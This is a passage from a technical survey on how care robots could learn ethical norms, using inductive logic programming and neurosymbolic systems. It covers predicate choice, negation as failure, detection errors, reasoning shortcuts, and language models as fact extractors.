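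Some of the workarounds are effective. "Never call both the nurse and the doctor" is a constraint, which XHAIL did not need to learn. FastLAS can learn it as a rule with the head `violated`, and a separate ASP program can then reject any plan that produces `violated`. FastLAS can also handle exceptions. It can learn both rules about promised insulin from the earlier example because they use `not` only with predicates that are already recorded.

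Preferences are harder to replace. MedEthEx learned which of two actions is preferable, and FastLAS could treat each such comparison as a case to classify. But the learned rules could then rank calling the nurse above waiting, waiting above entering the room, and entering the room above calling the nurse. ILASP avoids this by learning priorities, which always produce a consistent order. Law, Russo and Broda say ILASP can also learn choice rules, defaults and exceptions.

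Norms that need both recursion and negation cause the most trouble. For example, a norm might let anyone with access to a resident's records share that access with a colleague, unless the resident has objected. It needs recursion because each colleague can share access with the next, and negation because of the exception for objections. FastLAS cannot learn the recursion, and basic Popper cannot learn the exception. The designer must either write the part the learner cannot learn by hand or go back to ILASP and its full list of rules.

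### Norms of realistic size

The number of candidate rules is no longer a serious obstacle for norms that concern one person or one request at a time and depend on recorded facts. The access-control task has about 450 judged cases, far more than any ethical domain in the published work, and FastLAS solved it in seconds. But the learned rules contain no variables. Each request is in effect one row of a table, and the learner only has to find which entries matter. Norms about promises, privacy or fairness compare several people, so their rules need variables, and D'Asaro's toy task became impractical at five variables.

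Nobody has published a test that combines dozens of predicates, four or more variables and layered exceptions with real moral verdicts. A careful designer could make such a task manageable by limiting the variables, removing predicates that seem irrelevant and learning each norm separately. But all of these steps require knowing roughly what the norm will look like, and an open-world robot most needs a learner when its designers don't know this.

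FastLAS returns the policy that scores best under its scoring function, so a faster search would not have improved the access-control policy. Its nine rules would still let through about half of the requests that should have been denied. Either the forty denials were too few to show where the limits lay, or the scoring penalized wrongful grants too little. To correct that, someone would have to supply more denials or decide how much worse a wrongful grant is than a wrongful denial.

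## Where the predicates come from

More denials would improve the access-control policy only if the log recorded what made those requests improper. A learner's only information about a case is the predicates that describe it. If two cases have the same description but deserve opposite verdicts, any rule will get one of them wrong, however fast the search is.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how designers can turn principles into rules, using ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. When ALMI detects somebody on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call. The exception is meant to protect the person's autonomy, but an unconscious person cannot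 assent. The rule's two predicates, `HumanOnFloor` and `humanAssents`, have the same values for a conscious person who refuses help and an unconscious person who needs it, so a learner using only these predicates could not learn to treat the two cases differently, however many verdicts it was given.

Adding a third predicate, `userResponsive`, fixes the fault. The robot may then withhold the call only if the person responds but does not assent. The robot also needs a way to detect responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer. Calinescu and colleagues found the fault with a program that compares the rules with the robot's purpose, so somebody had to state beforehand that this purpose included helping an unresponsive person. The fault is easy to repeat. When they later describe the safeguard in the finished robot, they again leave out responsiveness and say that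 it blocks the call unless the person assents.

### Kinds of normative predicate

The difficulty of adding a predicate depends on how a robot could check it.

| Kind | Examples | How a robot could check it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded fact | a role, a test result | look it up | the record is missing or out of date |
| Physical fact | a distance, an object held, a person on the floor | measure it | bad light, a curtain in the way |
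| Mental or social fact | consent, distress, a private conversation | infer it from words, behaviour and setting | the same behaviour can mean different things |
| Evaluative term | harm, respect, fairness | apply a standard that people have chosen | people disagree about the standard |

The access-control task used only recorded facts, which helps explain why it could be so large. MedEthEx needed an ethicist because its scores for harm and autonomy are value judgments.

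When a predicate is hard to check, designers often replace it with one that is easier to check. Calinescu and colleagues call the replacement a proxy. They use assent as a proxy for autonomy, and a robot's voice recognition to detect assent. Something can be lost at each step. A user with a cognitive impairment might say yes without having understood the question, and the robot would record her assent.

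Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, work through a similar replacement for a care robot that opens curtains on request. The robot must leave the curtains closed if the user is undressed, unless she is highly distressed. To make "undressed" checkable, the user gives each kind of garment a score between 0 and 1. In one example, a dress scores 1, a nightgown 0.8, trousers 0.5, a T-shirt 0.4, and socks or a hat 0.1. She counts as dressed if the scores of the garments she is wearing total at least 0.8, so a T-shirt and trousers are enough but a T-shirt and a hat are not. For distress, the robot uses her age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate.

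The garment scores are reasonable, since the user is the best judge of what she is comfortable wearing in front of a window. The vital signs are a weaker proxy for distress, because exercise also raises the heart rate and somebody grieving quietly may have normal readings. Assadi and Inverardi use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, because being dressed and being distressed are matters of degree. But the robot must either open the curtains or leave them closed, so somebody still has to choose a threshold.

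### Open texture

Sometimes it is unclear whether a term applies even when a robot has all the facts. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this open texture. As *Metis AI* (2026) explains, Hart thought a legal concept has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt". Two residents whispering behind a closed door are clearly having a private conversation, and a resident making a speech at dinner clearly isn't. If two residents chatting in the corridor lower their voices as the robot passes, better microphones will not settle whether their conversation is private.

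A term can be open-textured even when nobody is disputing how it applies. *Metis AI* gives the example of someone deciding whether their own project has made "reasonable progress" under the vague terms of a grant. With other terms, disagreement is part of the concept. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as fairness and justice essentially contested, because people can legitimately go on disputing how to apply them.

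Dyoub and colleagues treat open texture as a reason to learn from cases. Even if nobody can define "private" in advance, a teacher can judge particular conversations and the learner can look for a pattern in those judgments, much as courts develop the meaning of a legal term. This is a good argument for learning, but the learner can only find patterns that its vocabulary can express. A robot that records whether the door is shut, but not whether people are whispering, cannot learn a boundary that depends on whispering. The boundary can also change over time. On the view that *Metis AI* takes from Wittgenstein, a community's continuing practice determines what a rule means in a new case, so a learner would need new judgments as the practice changed.

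### How long a fact lasts

Even a recorded fact can need interpretation. Hal's infection rule applies only if there is a positive COVID-19 record for the time of the outing, so it does not cover Sara, who tested positive two days before she asked to go to the gym. To get the refusal that Dyoub and colleagues describe, a designer could add a rule such as

```
infectious(P, T) :- positiveCovid(P, S), time(T),
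                    S <= T, T < S + 10.
```

and use `infectious` in the norm. The ten days here are only an illustration. A real figure would have to come from medicine, since Robin's verdicts contain nothing about how long an infection lasts.

The verdicts conflict with the assumption that infection persists for ten time points. The training data label p1's outing at time 2, when p1 tests positive, as unethical, but allow the one at time 3. Under the assumption, p1 is infectious on both outings, so the two cases have the same description but opposite verdicts. A learner that used `infectious` instead of the raw test results would find no rule that fits both.

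The time points in the training data have no unit, so a charitable reader could take each one to be a fortnight. Sara's test and her request would then fall within the same time point, p1 would have recovered by the next one, and everything would be consistent. But the designer also chooses the unit, so this reading only moves the assumption about persistence into that choice.

Every predicate that changes over time needs a decision like this. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, while a robot processes its sensor readings in fractions of a second. Unlike an infection, consent also ends if the person withdraws it.

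### Detection errors

The disclosure norm has four conditions: X is ill, Y is present, Z is present, and Z is not entitled to know about the illness. Suppose the robot reads each condition correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent. The probability that all four readings are correct is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81,

so in almost one situation in five the robot has at least one of them wrong. With ten conditions the figure falls to 60%, and with twenty to 36%. For all four readings to be correct 95% of the time, each would have to be correct about 98.7% of the time.

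Assuming that the errors are independent makes less difference here than one might expect. If the errors never coincided, all four readings would be correct 80% of the time. If they always coincided, for instance because the lights were off, all four would be correct 95% of the time. A wrong reading also does not always change the verdict, which matters more. If Z is out of the room, the norm does not apply to him, whatever the robot believes about his entitlement. The 81% is therefore the share of situations the robot describes correctly, and its verdicts may be right somewhat more often.

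These errors also affect learning. Hal's six insulin cases depend on a single predicate, and at 95% accuracy there is about a 74% chance that all six descriptions are correct. One mistake would give two cases the same description but opposite verdicts, and XHAIL would then find no rule that fits all six. A learner that tolerates errors, such as FastLAS with penalties, would do better.

Rare violations create a further problem. Suppose a robot checks its planned actions with a detector that recognises 95% of violations but also wrongly flags 5% of acceptable actions. If 1% of planned actions are violations, then 10,000 planned actions include 100 violations and 9,900 acceptable actions.

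| | Violations | Acceptable actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |
| Alarm | 95 | 495 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are right. This assumes that the detector is equally reliable in every situation and that the 1% violation rate is accurate. If 10% of the actions were violations, 68% of the alarms would be right.

The robot could check each action twice and act only if both checks raise an alarm. If the checks were independent, 78% of these double alarms would be right, although the robot would miss about 10% of violations instead of 5%. But two checks using the same camera are unlikely to be independent. Reducing the false-alarm rate is a surer improvement. The designer would have to cut it from 5% to about 1% for half of the alarms to be right.

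A robot that obeyed every alarm would refuse about five acceptable actions for each violation it prevented. That may be tolerable if the action is passing on gossip about somebody's illness, but it would be much worse if the action were calling an ambulance.

### When a missed detection becomes a fact

If a camera misses Z, the program has no fact `present(z, t)`, and under negation as failure it treats Z as absent. The direction of the resulting error depends on how the designer wrote the rule.

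| Norm | What the robot misses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Taking insulin | that the owner is not diabetic | refuses to take it |
| Going out | a positive test | takes an infectious resident out |
| Disclosure | Z's presence | reveals the illness in front of Z |
| Disclosure | Z's entitlement to know | stays silent |
| Fall, original rule | the person's "yes" | does not call for help |
| Fall, repaired rule | that the person answered | calls for help, even if the answer was "no" |

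The insulin and infection rules come from the same paper but have opposite defaults. When information is missing, Hal is cautious about insulin and permissive about infection, simply because the insulin rule depends on a fact being absent and the infection rule on a fact being present.

Lecturers on ASP sometimes introduce negation as failure with the presumption of innocence, which Nebel, Wölfl and Lindner (2016) write as `innocent :- not guilty`. This default is deliberate, since the law treats a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. A robot's designer makes a similar choice for every negated condition, and refusing to act is not always the safe option. Under the original fall rule, if the microphone misses a quiet "yes", the person stays on the floor without help. The repaired rule only reduces this risk. If the robot hears a reply but does not recognise it as a "yes",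 it is still forbidden to call, but for one minute instead of four.

The classical negation that Gelfond and Lifschitz added offers a way to avoid guessing. As Lierler (2024) explains in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, it allows three answers to a question: yes if the answer set contains p, no if it contains the classical negation of p, and unknown if it contains neither. A designer who is sure that the records are complete can add the rule `-p :- not p`, where the minus sign is classical negation, and every "unknown" becomes a "no". A designer who is less sure can make the robot ask:

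```
ask(P, T) :- person(P), time(T),
             not positive(P, T), not -positive(P, T).
```

This helps when information is missing, but not when it is wrong. If Z is sitting behind a curtain, the vision system may well report that only X and Y are in the room. The program then has an answer, so nothing prompts it to ask.

### Predicate invention

Some ILP systems can create predicates that are in neither the examples nor the background knowledge, which researchers call predicate invention. Cropper and Dumančić illustrate it with a learner that has to define `grandparent` but has only the predicates `mother` and `father`. It can learn:

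```
grandparent(A, B) :- inv(A, C), inv(C, B).
inv(A, B) :- mother(A, B).
inv(A, B) :- father(A, B).
```

The learner has invented `inv`, which a person would call "parent". Without it, the definition would need four rules, one for each combination of mother and father. A learner could also invent the predicate `excepted` from the earlier discussion of layered exceptions.

An invented predicate cannot add information about a case. We can replace `inv` in the first rule with its definition, which leaves four longer rules that mention only `mother` and `father`. Recursive invented predicates are more powerful because they can describe chains of any length, but their truth still depends only on the facts supplied. Every invented predicate therefore has the same value in any two cases with the same facts. A learner with only `HumanOnFloor` and `humanAssents` could invent predicates indefinitely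 and never distinguish the unconscious person from the one who refuses.

Invention can still be valuable when the relevant information is present but scattered. *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2021) compares it to Galileo's invention of acceleration, which was a great advance even though it combines distance and time, which people could already measure. If ALMI recorded every movement and sound, a learner might invent a good substitute for `userResponsive`, such as "has neither moved nor spoken since falling".

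Cropper and Morel describe predicate invention as "notoriously difficult" and add that most ILP systems do not support it. One reason, according to *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021), is that the learner has to decide how many arguments the new predicate should have and in what order. Older methods looked for similarities or differences between existing formulas and, according to *Theory reconstruction* (2016), tended to produce too many predicates, many of them useless. *Turning 30* (2020) describes a later method that groups similar objects and relations in the background knowledge and makes each group a predicate. This improved performance on later learning tasks, although the method had not used those tasks to choose its groups. In a care home, such groups would also need names before anyone could judge whether they were morally relevant.

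### Learning to build towers

A robotics study shows how much a learner can do with a well-chosen vocabulary. In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, Borys and Stepanova (2026) used Popper to learn rules for building towers of blocks on a grid of nine squares. Stone goes at the bottom, then brick, glass and wood. One tower stands in the centre and the others on permitted squares next to it. The demonstrations include correct towers and mistakes, such as stone on top of glass.

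The researchers gave the learner almost everything except the rules. The background knowledge described each block's material, colour and shape, which levels follow one another, which squares are adjacent and where the centre is. It also included tools for handling lists. Borys and Stepanova divided the task into three predicates and told Popper to learn them in order:

1. which material belongs at which level
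2. what counts as a tower, using the first predicate
3. where towers may stand.

The training towers were two or three blocks high. In the tests, the robot also had to build a four-block tower, with new blocks and on squares that had been unavailable during training. Across 40 such evaluations, the learner needed an average of 243 demonstrations in total to recover all three predicates exactly and complete every test task. When the researchers selected informative demonstrations by hand, 77 were enough. Learning and planning took a few seconds per task on an ordinary processor.

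The success on taller towers is real generalisation, because Popper learned that a tower is a correct block with a correct tower on top of it, and this recursive definition works at any height. The success on unseen objects is more modest, because the robot received the new blocks' materials as facts. The only new material was wood. No training example showed it, so the researchers added its rule by hand to test whether the system could combine learned rules with rules from another source.

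One program generated the demonstrations from the correct rules, and another supplied every fact about the scene without error, so the study used no cameras or real blocks. Borys and Stepanova name the dependence on "manual engineering" as a main limitation, since people had to choose the predicates to learn, the encoding of the demonstrations and the restrictions on the rules. They plan to add perception and want to break complicated properties, such as whether a jug is full, into simpler ones that a detector can judge more reliably. This helps only if the simpler judgements are very accurate. If four judgements are each right 99% of the time, all four are right 96% of the time, which is slightly better than one detector at 95%, but at 98% each, all four are right only 92% of the time.

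### The case for a hand-made vocabulary

Defenders of symbolic learning think the hand-made vocabulary is worth the effort because people can inspect it and find faults like the one in the original fall rule. Lawyers, carers and users can join the discussion because they can understand predicates like `humanAssents`. Calinescu and colleagues also keep the rules separate from the rest of the robot's software, so that when an emergency procedure changes, its operators can update the rules without retraining the whole system.

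The other advantage is reuse. Dyoub and colleagues note that a system can store learned rules in its background knowledge and use them in later tasks, as the tower study did when it used the rule about materials to learn what a tower is. Calinescu and colleagues propose shared collections of requirements for particular kinds of application. If the makers of care robots had such a collection, the lesson about unresponsive people would have to be learned only once.

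Reuse works best for predicates about recorded and physical facts. A distance in metres means the same in every care home, and a test result means nearly the same. But one resident's definition of "dressed" may be wrong for another resident, and a hospital ward's standard of privacy would be too loose for a bedroom at home. The predicates that would save the most ethical work are therefore the hardest to share. They are also likely to be difficult and costly to obtain, as Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues warn that suitable background knowledge of any kind can be.

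Calinescu and colleagues accept that some robots will fail this process. They say the project should stop if the designers cannot find a workable combination of rules and abilities, and they count this as a positive outcome. That policy is sensible for a robot with a defined job, but in an open setting the designers may not know a user's preferences or a household's customs until the robot is there. Calinescu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, and part of the difficulty is that the robot has to perceive the relevant signals. Designers can discover that `userResponsive` is missing by inspecting the rules, but they cannot learn from the rules how often the robot will recognise a faint reply from the floor. Calinescu and colleagues suggest using deep learning to recognise such signals.

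## Networks trained to supply the predicates

A rule learner needs facts such as `distressed(ada)`, but a microphone produces a stream of numbers. A neural front-end is a neural network that turns raw input into such facts. People can teach it what "distressed" means by labelling recordings one at a time, or they can train it using only verdicts on the robot's actions. The second method takes far less labelling, but the network may learn the wrong predicate even if the system gets every verdict right.

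### One recording in three designs

Suppose a robot is reading a medication reminder aloud when it records the resident crying quietly. Its teacher decides that it should pause. The norm behind this verdict is that the robot must pause if the resident is distressed or has raised her voice:

```
pause(X) :- distressed(X).
pause(X) :- raised_voice(X).
```

The simplest design is a pipeline, in which somebody has already trained the network on labelled recordings. Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2021), in *FFNSL*, describe a system of this kind. Its network might label the recording "distressed, voice not raised" with a confidence of 0.9. FFNSL writes this label as facts, adds the teacher's verdict, and gives the example a penalty that reflects the confidence. ILASP or FastLAS then looks for the rules H with the lowest score:

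score(H) = length of H + penalties of the examples H gets wrong.

If the network were less confident, the penalty would be smaller, and the learner could more easily give up this example for a shorter rule. The network stays the same throughout.

In joint training, the network and the rules develop together. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) introduced NSIL, which starts with an untrained network. Its only label for the recording is the verdict "pause". If its current rules are the two above, three descriptions would explain the verdict: the resident is distressed, has raised her voice, or both. NSIL adjusts the network to raise the combined probability of these three descriptions. It then checks which verdicts the system still gets wrong, changes the rule learner's penalties accordingly, and learns the rules again.

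A clustering system first trains a network to predict the verdict without any rules. To make its prediction, the network converts each recording into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar recordings tend to have similar embeddings. *A-NeSI* (2022) explains that a system called Embed2Sym groups the embeddings into clusters and then uses symbolic reasoning to decide which concept each cluster stands for. The quiet crying would be in a cluster with other recordings of crying, and the system would have to work out that this cluster means "distressed". Embed2Sym needs the rules in advance for this step. Its successor, Embed2Rule, gives the clusters approximate labels and learns the rules from them.

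### Labels before rules

Cunnington and colleagues tested FFNSL on four tasks. In one, four players each play a card, and the highest card in the first player's suit wins. The network recognises the 52 cards, and the learner has to find the rule for winning. The other three tasks are to decide whether a Sudoku grid of handwritten digits is valid, to predict a crop's yield from a photograph of its leaves, and to sort photographs of rooms into broad categories.

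The researchers then made the network less reliable by swapping some of the cards for cards from other decks, turning digits on their side and changing the colours of the crop photographs. FFNSL still learned more accurate rules than a random forest or a neural network that used the same front-end, even when the other two had much more data. With equal amounts of data, FFNSL stayed ahead until the researchers had altered about 80% of the test images.

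The confidence scores can be unreliable because a standard network only compares the classes it was trained on, so it can assign high confidence to an image that belongs to none of them. FFNSL then attaches a large penalty to a false description. Cunnington and colleagues also tried a network trained to assign lower confidence to unfamiliar images. A care robot would need something similar if its network had learned to recognize distress from actors and then had to assess a resident whose speech had changed after a stroke.

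### Learning from the final answer

NSIL's training is easiest to follow with digits. Suppose the system sees images of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 2, and the only label is their sum, 3. If the current rule is addition, four pairs of digits explain the label: (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0). The network's probability for the label is the sum of the probabilities of these explanations:

P(label) = Σ P(first digit) × P(second digit), over all pairs that give the label.

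For example, the network might give the first image a probability of 0.1 of being a 0, 0.6 of being a 1 and 0.3 of being a 2. For the second image, it might give 0.4 for a 1, 0.5 for a 2 and 0.1 for a 3. The total probability that the digits sum to 3 is 0.01 + 0.30 + 0.12 + 0 = 0.43, and training increases it. This pair alone does not show which explanation is right, but the same digits also appear in pairs with other sums, which gradually rule out the wrong ones.

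NSIL also has to correct its rules. If it misses the label 3 in 80% of the cases where that label applies, it divides 80 penalty points equally among the four pairs of digits that explain a 3. This puts 20 points against each pair giving the label 3. When the network is confident about a pair of digits, that counts in favour of the current rule.

The tests covered running sums and products of digits, arithmetic and logical operations on two digits, and the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. That problem requires choosing a few elements so that every set in a collection contains at least one of them. NSIL was more accurate than purely neural systems and needed far fewer examples. It also recognised digits about as well as a network trained on labelled digits.

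NSIL keeps penalties for every combination of concepts and label. Two digits with 19 possible sums give 1,900 combinations, and four different cards with four possible winners would give about 26 million. The designer also has to list the possible concepts in advance, so joint training saves the work of labelling but not of choosing the vocabulary.

### Faster training in 2026

NSIL trains its network with NeurASP, which can also be used on its own when the rules are already known. NeurASP has to find every explanation of each label, and it often timed out on harder tasks. Rader and Russo (2026), in *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching*, rewrote it to avoid repeated work. The original version searched for explanations separately for each of 30,000 digit pairs, although the pairs have only 19 different sums. The new version searches once per sum and stores the result. It also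 processes all the explanations together instead of one at a time, which cut one calculation with 10,000 explanations from 24 seconds to 0.03 seconds.

| Task | Concepts | Explanations per label | Old time | New time | Final answers correct | Concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two digits | 10 | 5 | 10 minutes | 27 seconds | 97% | 98% |
| Find a given digit among five | 10 | 50,000 | 4.2 hours | 12 minutes | 98% | 96% |
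| Add two cards | 52 | 27 | 46 minutes | 6 minutes | 97% | 98% |
| Add three cards | 52 | 950 | about 4 days (estimated) | 2 hours | 83% | 94% |
| Add four cards | 52 | 40,130 | over 100 days (estimated) | 18 hours | 60% | 86% |

The card tasks use real photographs, and each card has its own value. Accuracy falls with more cards mainly because the system must recognise every card correctly. If it recognises 94% of single cards, it should get all three right about 83% of the time, which matches the result. Recognition also gets worse as the number of explanations grows, since the network can improve its score by moving towards any of them.

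This is a bad sign for norms, because a verdict contains much less information than a sum. With twenty yes-or-no predicates and two verdicts, at least one verdict must have more than 500,000 explanations, 13 times as many as the hardest card task. Rader and Russo report that even the new NeurASP cannot handle a task of finding a digit among twenty, which has millions of explanations.

Embed2Sym can solve that task, but it performs poorly with many concepts. It timed out after 24 hours on all the card tasks, because there are up to 52! ways to match 52 clusters to 52 cards. *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2024) reports an earlier failure on the card game from FFNSL, where the standard version of Embed2Sym did not even separate the cards into 52 clusters.

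Another option is to replace the ASP solver with a neural one. *Neural Decision–Propagation for Answer Set Programming* (Eiter, Inoue and Moriyama, 2026) describes such a system. Training it to add two digits took 160 seconds, compared with 1,612 seconds for the old NeurASP. On the search among five digits, it reached 98%, while the old NeurASP timed out at 60%. Much of that gap probably came from NeurASP's old code, since the new version also reaches 98%. The neural system works with given rules and does not yet support constraints or choice rules.

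### Right verdicts from wrong concepts

Rader and Russo also tried a version of the card task in which different cards can have the same value. The value is the card's rank times a number for its suit, so the three of clubs (3 × 2) and the two of spades (2 × 3) both count as 6. With two cards, NeurASP got 98% of the sums right but recognised only 67% of the cards. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which the network learns the wrong concepts but still produces the right final answers.

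The 67% figure is about what one would expect, because the 52 cards have only 34 different values and the sums don't distinguish cards of equal value. A network that guesses among such cards will be right about 34 times in 52, or 65%, and more training on the same sums would not help.

The norm about pausing allows the same kind of error. The table shows four kinds of recording and the labels from a network that has swapped the two predicates.

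| Recording | True description | Verdict | Swapped network's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm conversation | neither | continue | neither |
| Quiet crying | distressed | pause | raised voice |
| Cheering at a football match | raised voice | pause | distressed |
| Screaming in pain | both | pause | both |

The swapped network gives the right verdict every time, so its training error is zero. Reading the rules would not reveal the fault either, because the rules are correct. The trouble starts when somebody adds a norm that uses only one of the predicates:

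```
call_nurse(X) :- distressed(X).
```

The robot now calls a nurse for the football fan and ignores the resident who is crying.

Swapping is only one possible error. The network must label calm conversation as "neither", but it can give each of the other three kinds any of the three remaining labels. That makes 3³ = 27 labelling schemes with no training error, only one of which is right. Joint training adds another danger because it favours short rules. If the network labelled all three kinds "distressed", the single rule "pause if distressed" would fit every verdict, and the learner would not need the rule about raised voices.

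The remedies differ in how many labels they need:

- Regularization adds a term to the training objective that steers the network away from certain solutions, and it needs no new labels. Rader and Russo call it promising but have not tried it with NeurASP. In this example, a term that stopped the network from merging different kinds of recording would reduce the 27 schemes to six. The swapped scheme would be one of the six.
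- Direct labels are more reliable. If somebody also labels recordings of quiet crying, two schemes remain, and labelling the cheering as well leaves only the right one. Each kind needs enough labelled recordings for the network to recognise it in other voices.
- Verdicts on further norms also help. A verdict on whether to call a nurse separates the cheering from the other two, and a verdict on a norm that depends only on raised voices settles the rest. But this costs two more verdicts per recording, and "call a nurse" is then just a label for distress under another name.

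FFNSL avoids this type of shortcut because its network learns from direct labels, but this requires labelling all the concepts in advance. Using fewer labels can substantially worsen a system's results. Eiter and colleagues trained a digit recogniser on smaller and smaller shares of its labelled data and used it in 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. With all the labels, the recogniser identified 99.3% of the digits correctly and their system solved 95% of the puzzles. With 1% of the labels, those figures fell to 96.9% and 74%.

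Labels for digits are undisputed, but two carers may disagree about whether a resident is distressed, and the network will learn the judgement of whoever labelled the data.

### Rules inside the network

Fully differentiable rule learners build the rules into the network, so that one training process adjusts both the concepts and the rules in small numerical steps. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, γILP, which groups images into clusters and learns rules about those clusters without labels for what the images show.

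Unlike an invented predicate in ordinary ILP, a cluster can capture a difference that nobody recorded, provided the difference is visible in the image.

One test of γILP used synthetic scenes of coloured circles, squares and triangles, with 30 scenes for training and 30 for testing. γILP found the right rule for "contains a red object" and "contains a triangle", and classified all the test scenes correctly. Its accuracy fell to 75% on a harder pattern, which needed one pair of objects with the same shape and colour and another pair with the same shape but different colours. These results are the best of ten runs. The rule it learned for the harder pattern required only the pair with different colours, so it also accepted scenes that lacked the other pair.

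γILP also learned relations between handwritten digits, such as "less than", but it did not learn complete rules for multiples of three or five within the time limit. Those rules need four and six variables, and the disclosure norm also has four.

A related system, NeurRL, learns rules about curves such as heartbeat recordings. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) tests it on 13 datasets with between 56 and 9,236 curves each. The extracted rules were right 84% of the time on average, compared with 89% for the network they came from and 86% for the best competing method. Training took between 35 and 120 seconds on the five datasets used to compare running times. One rule assigns a heartbeat to the target class if the signal falls early in the recording and rises again a little later. A doctor could check that rule against a chart, but it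 describes only the curve's shape, not what the shape means.

Neither system learns rules with negation as failure, so a norm with an exception would need a positive condition in place of the negated one, as it does in Popper. A designer also still chooses the number of clusters. Gao and colleagues gave γILP ten for the digit tasks, one for each digit, but nobody knows how many the morally relevant situations in a care home would need.

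None of the tests described so far involves norms. They use digits, cards, coloured shapes, sensor curves, and photographs of crops and rooms, and people rarely dispute their labels. In *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming*, Rader and Russo (2025) criticise the field for using simple inputs, relying on hand-written background knowledge and tightly restricting the search for rules, but they find that neurosymbolic systems are often more accurate than purely neural ones.

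### A detector trained by the logic

The test closest to a social norm is a company's evaluation of its own product. Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov (2026), in the Brainyblaze Dynamics white paper *XLOG*, test the company's logic programming engine on CAVIAR, the video collection used to evaluate OLED. Earlier learners were given a hand-set predicate for whether two people are close. XLOG replaced it with a small network that takes the two people's coordinates as input. The network is trained without closeness labels, using only how well rules that include its output explain when people are meeting.

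In the first test, the system had to say at each moment whether two people were meeting. It found the same two rules with either version of the predicate: two people are meeting if they are close and both active, or close and both inactive. The average F1 was 0.83 with the learned detector and 0.79 with the hand-set one. Results were identical on two of the three data splits, so the whole improvement comes from the third.

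The network learned a useful predicate without direct labels. But closeness is easy to calculate from coordinates, and human annotators still supplied the facts about who was active. The result is therefore weak evidence that a network could learn distress from sound, or even closeness from pixels.

The detector failed when the system had to learn rules for when a meeting starts and ends. Across ten splits by video segment, F1 was 0.73 with the hand-set predicate and 0.001 with the learned one. On nine splits, the search rejected every rule that used the learned detector because none explained enough of the few recorded starts. The rule it accepted on the remaining split never applied to people who were far apart, but it caught only 27% of those who were close, so a robot that relied on it to protect private conversations would miss most of them. Dubrovin and colleagues blame the way the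 search selects rules and say the network did learn closeness.

They also found that the standard version of CAVIAR contains duplicated material, and that two videos appear in both the training and the test file. When they removed the duplicates and kept related scenes together, F1 for meetings fell to zero, even with the hand-set predicate. One group of related scenes contains 1,323 of the 1,812 video frames with a meeting. The rule that explains those frames covers none of the other 489.

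The learned detector was not used in this test, so the failure comes from the rule and the data. The result also casts some doubt on the scores of earlier learners such as OLED, which may be partly due to testing on scenes that were also in their training data. Rules about behaviour may still transfer, since the cleaned collection has only 11 usable examples of a meeting starting, and a rule for people moving together reached an F1 of 0.45.

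A further experiment, without any neural network, measured how much a missing predicate lowers F1. XLOG had to learn when two ships at sea are having a rendezvous, from 11 predicates about their distance, speed and position. F1 was 0.67 with ordinary rules and 0.74 when each rule had a learned weight. Adding one predicate, for whether the encounter lasts at least 240 seconds, raised F1 to 0.997 with either method. Dubrovin and colleagues knew which predicate to add because a hand-written rule with that time limit had produced the labels.

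## Language and vision models as sources of facts and rules

A care home, unlike the ship data, has no hand-written rule from which to copy a missing predicate, so someone must think of it. Pretrained models can help. Language models are trained on vast amounts of text, and vision-language models on pictures as well, so they can apply words such as "asleep" or "upset" to scenes that no designer has listed. In a norm learner, they can turn scenes or text into facts, propose predicates and mode declarations, or write whole rules for a solver to test.

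### Turning scenes and text into facts

Zhun Yang, Adam Ishay and Joohyung Lee built an early system of this kind in 2023. As Rader and Russo describe it, the prompt gives a language model a few worked examples, and the model extracts ASP facts from a puzzle or story. A solver combines these facts with hand-written rules, such as rules about how positions relate to each other, and derives the answer. The combined system solved robot planning tasks that the language model alone got wrong.

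NeSyGPT, which Cunnington and colleagues introduced in 2024, does something similar for pictures. It puts a fixed question, such as "What number is this?", to BLIP, a vision-language model from 2022. NeSyGPT matches BLIP's free-text answer to the closest entry in a list of permitted concepts, and ILASP learns rules from the result. A care robot could ask "Is the person on the floor responding?" and obtain `userResponsive` without a purpose-built detector. But if the list contains only "yes" and "no", an answer such as "it is too dark to tell" will become one of the two. BLIP also needed extra training on labelled pictures before it could handle playing cards and diseased plants. Newer models may not need this training.

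A solver can reduce the effect of a vision model's wrong guess. ASP-VQA, a 2022 system that answers questions about images, keeps every label whose confidence passes a threshold and lets the solver choose among them. A robot could also keep several labels in order to be cautious. If a shape behind a curtain might be a visitor or a coat, the robot would talk about someone's illness only if the norm permitted it in both cases.

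Solvers also expose contradictions. Yang, Ishay and Lee's system found conflicting information in over 10% of the items in one collection of spatial puzzles. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that about 15% of the examples in a collection of family stories were inconsistent or ambiguous. One example described Theresa as both Darnell's mother and Darnell's sister, and the solver could trace the conflict to its source. But a solver can expose an error this way only if the error contradicts something else in the program, so it may miss cases where a model mistakes politeness for consent.

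### Proposing the vocabulary

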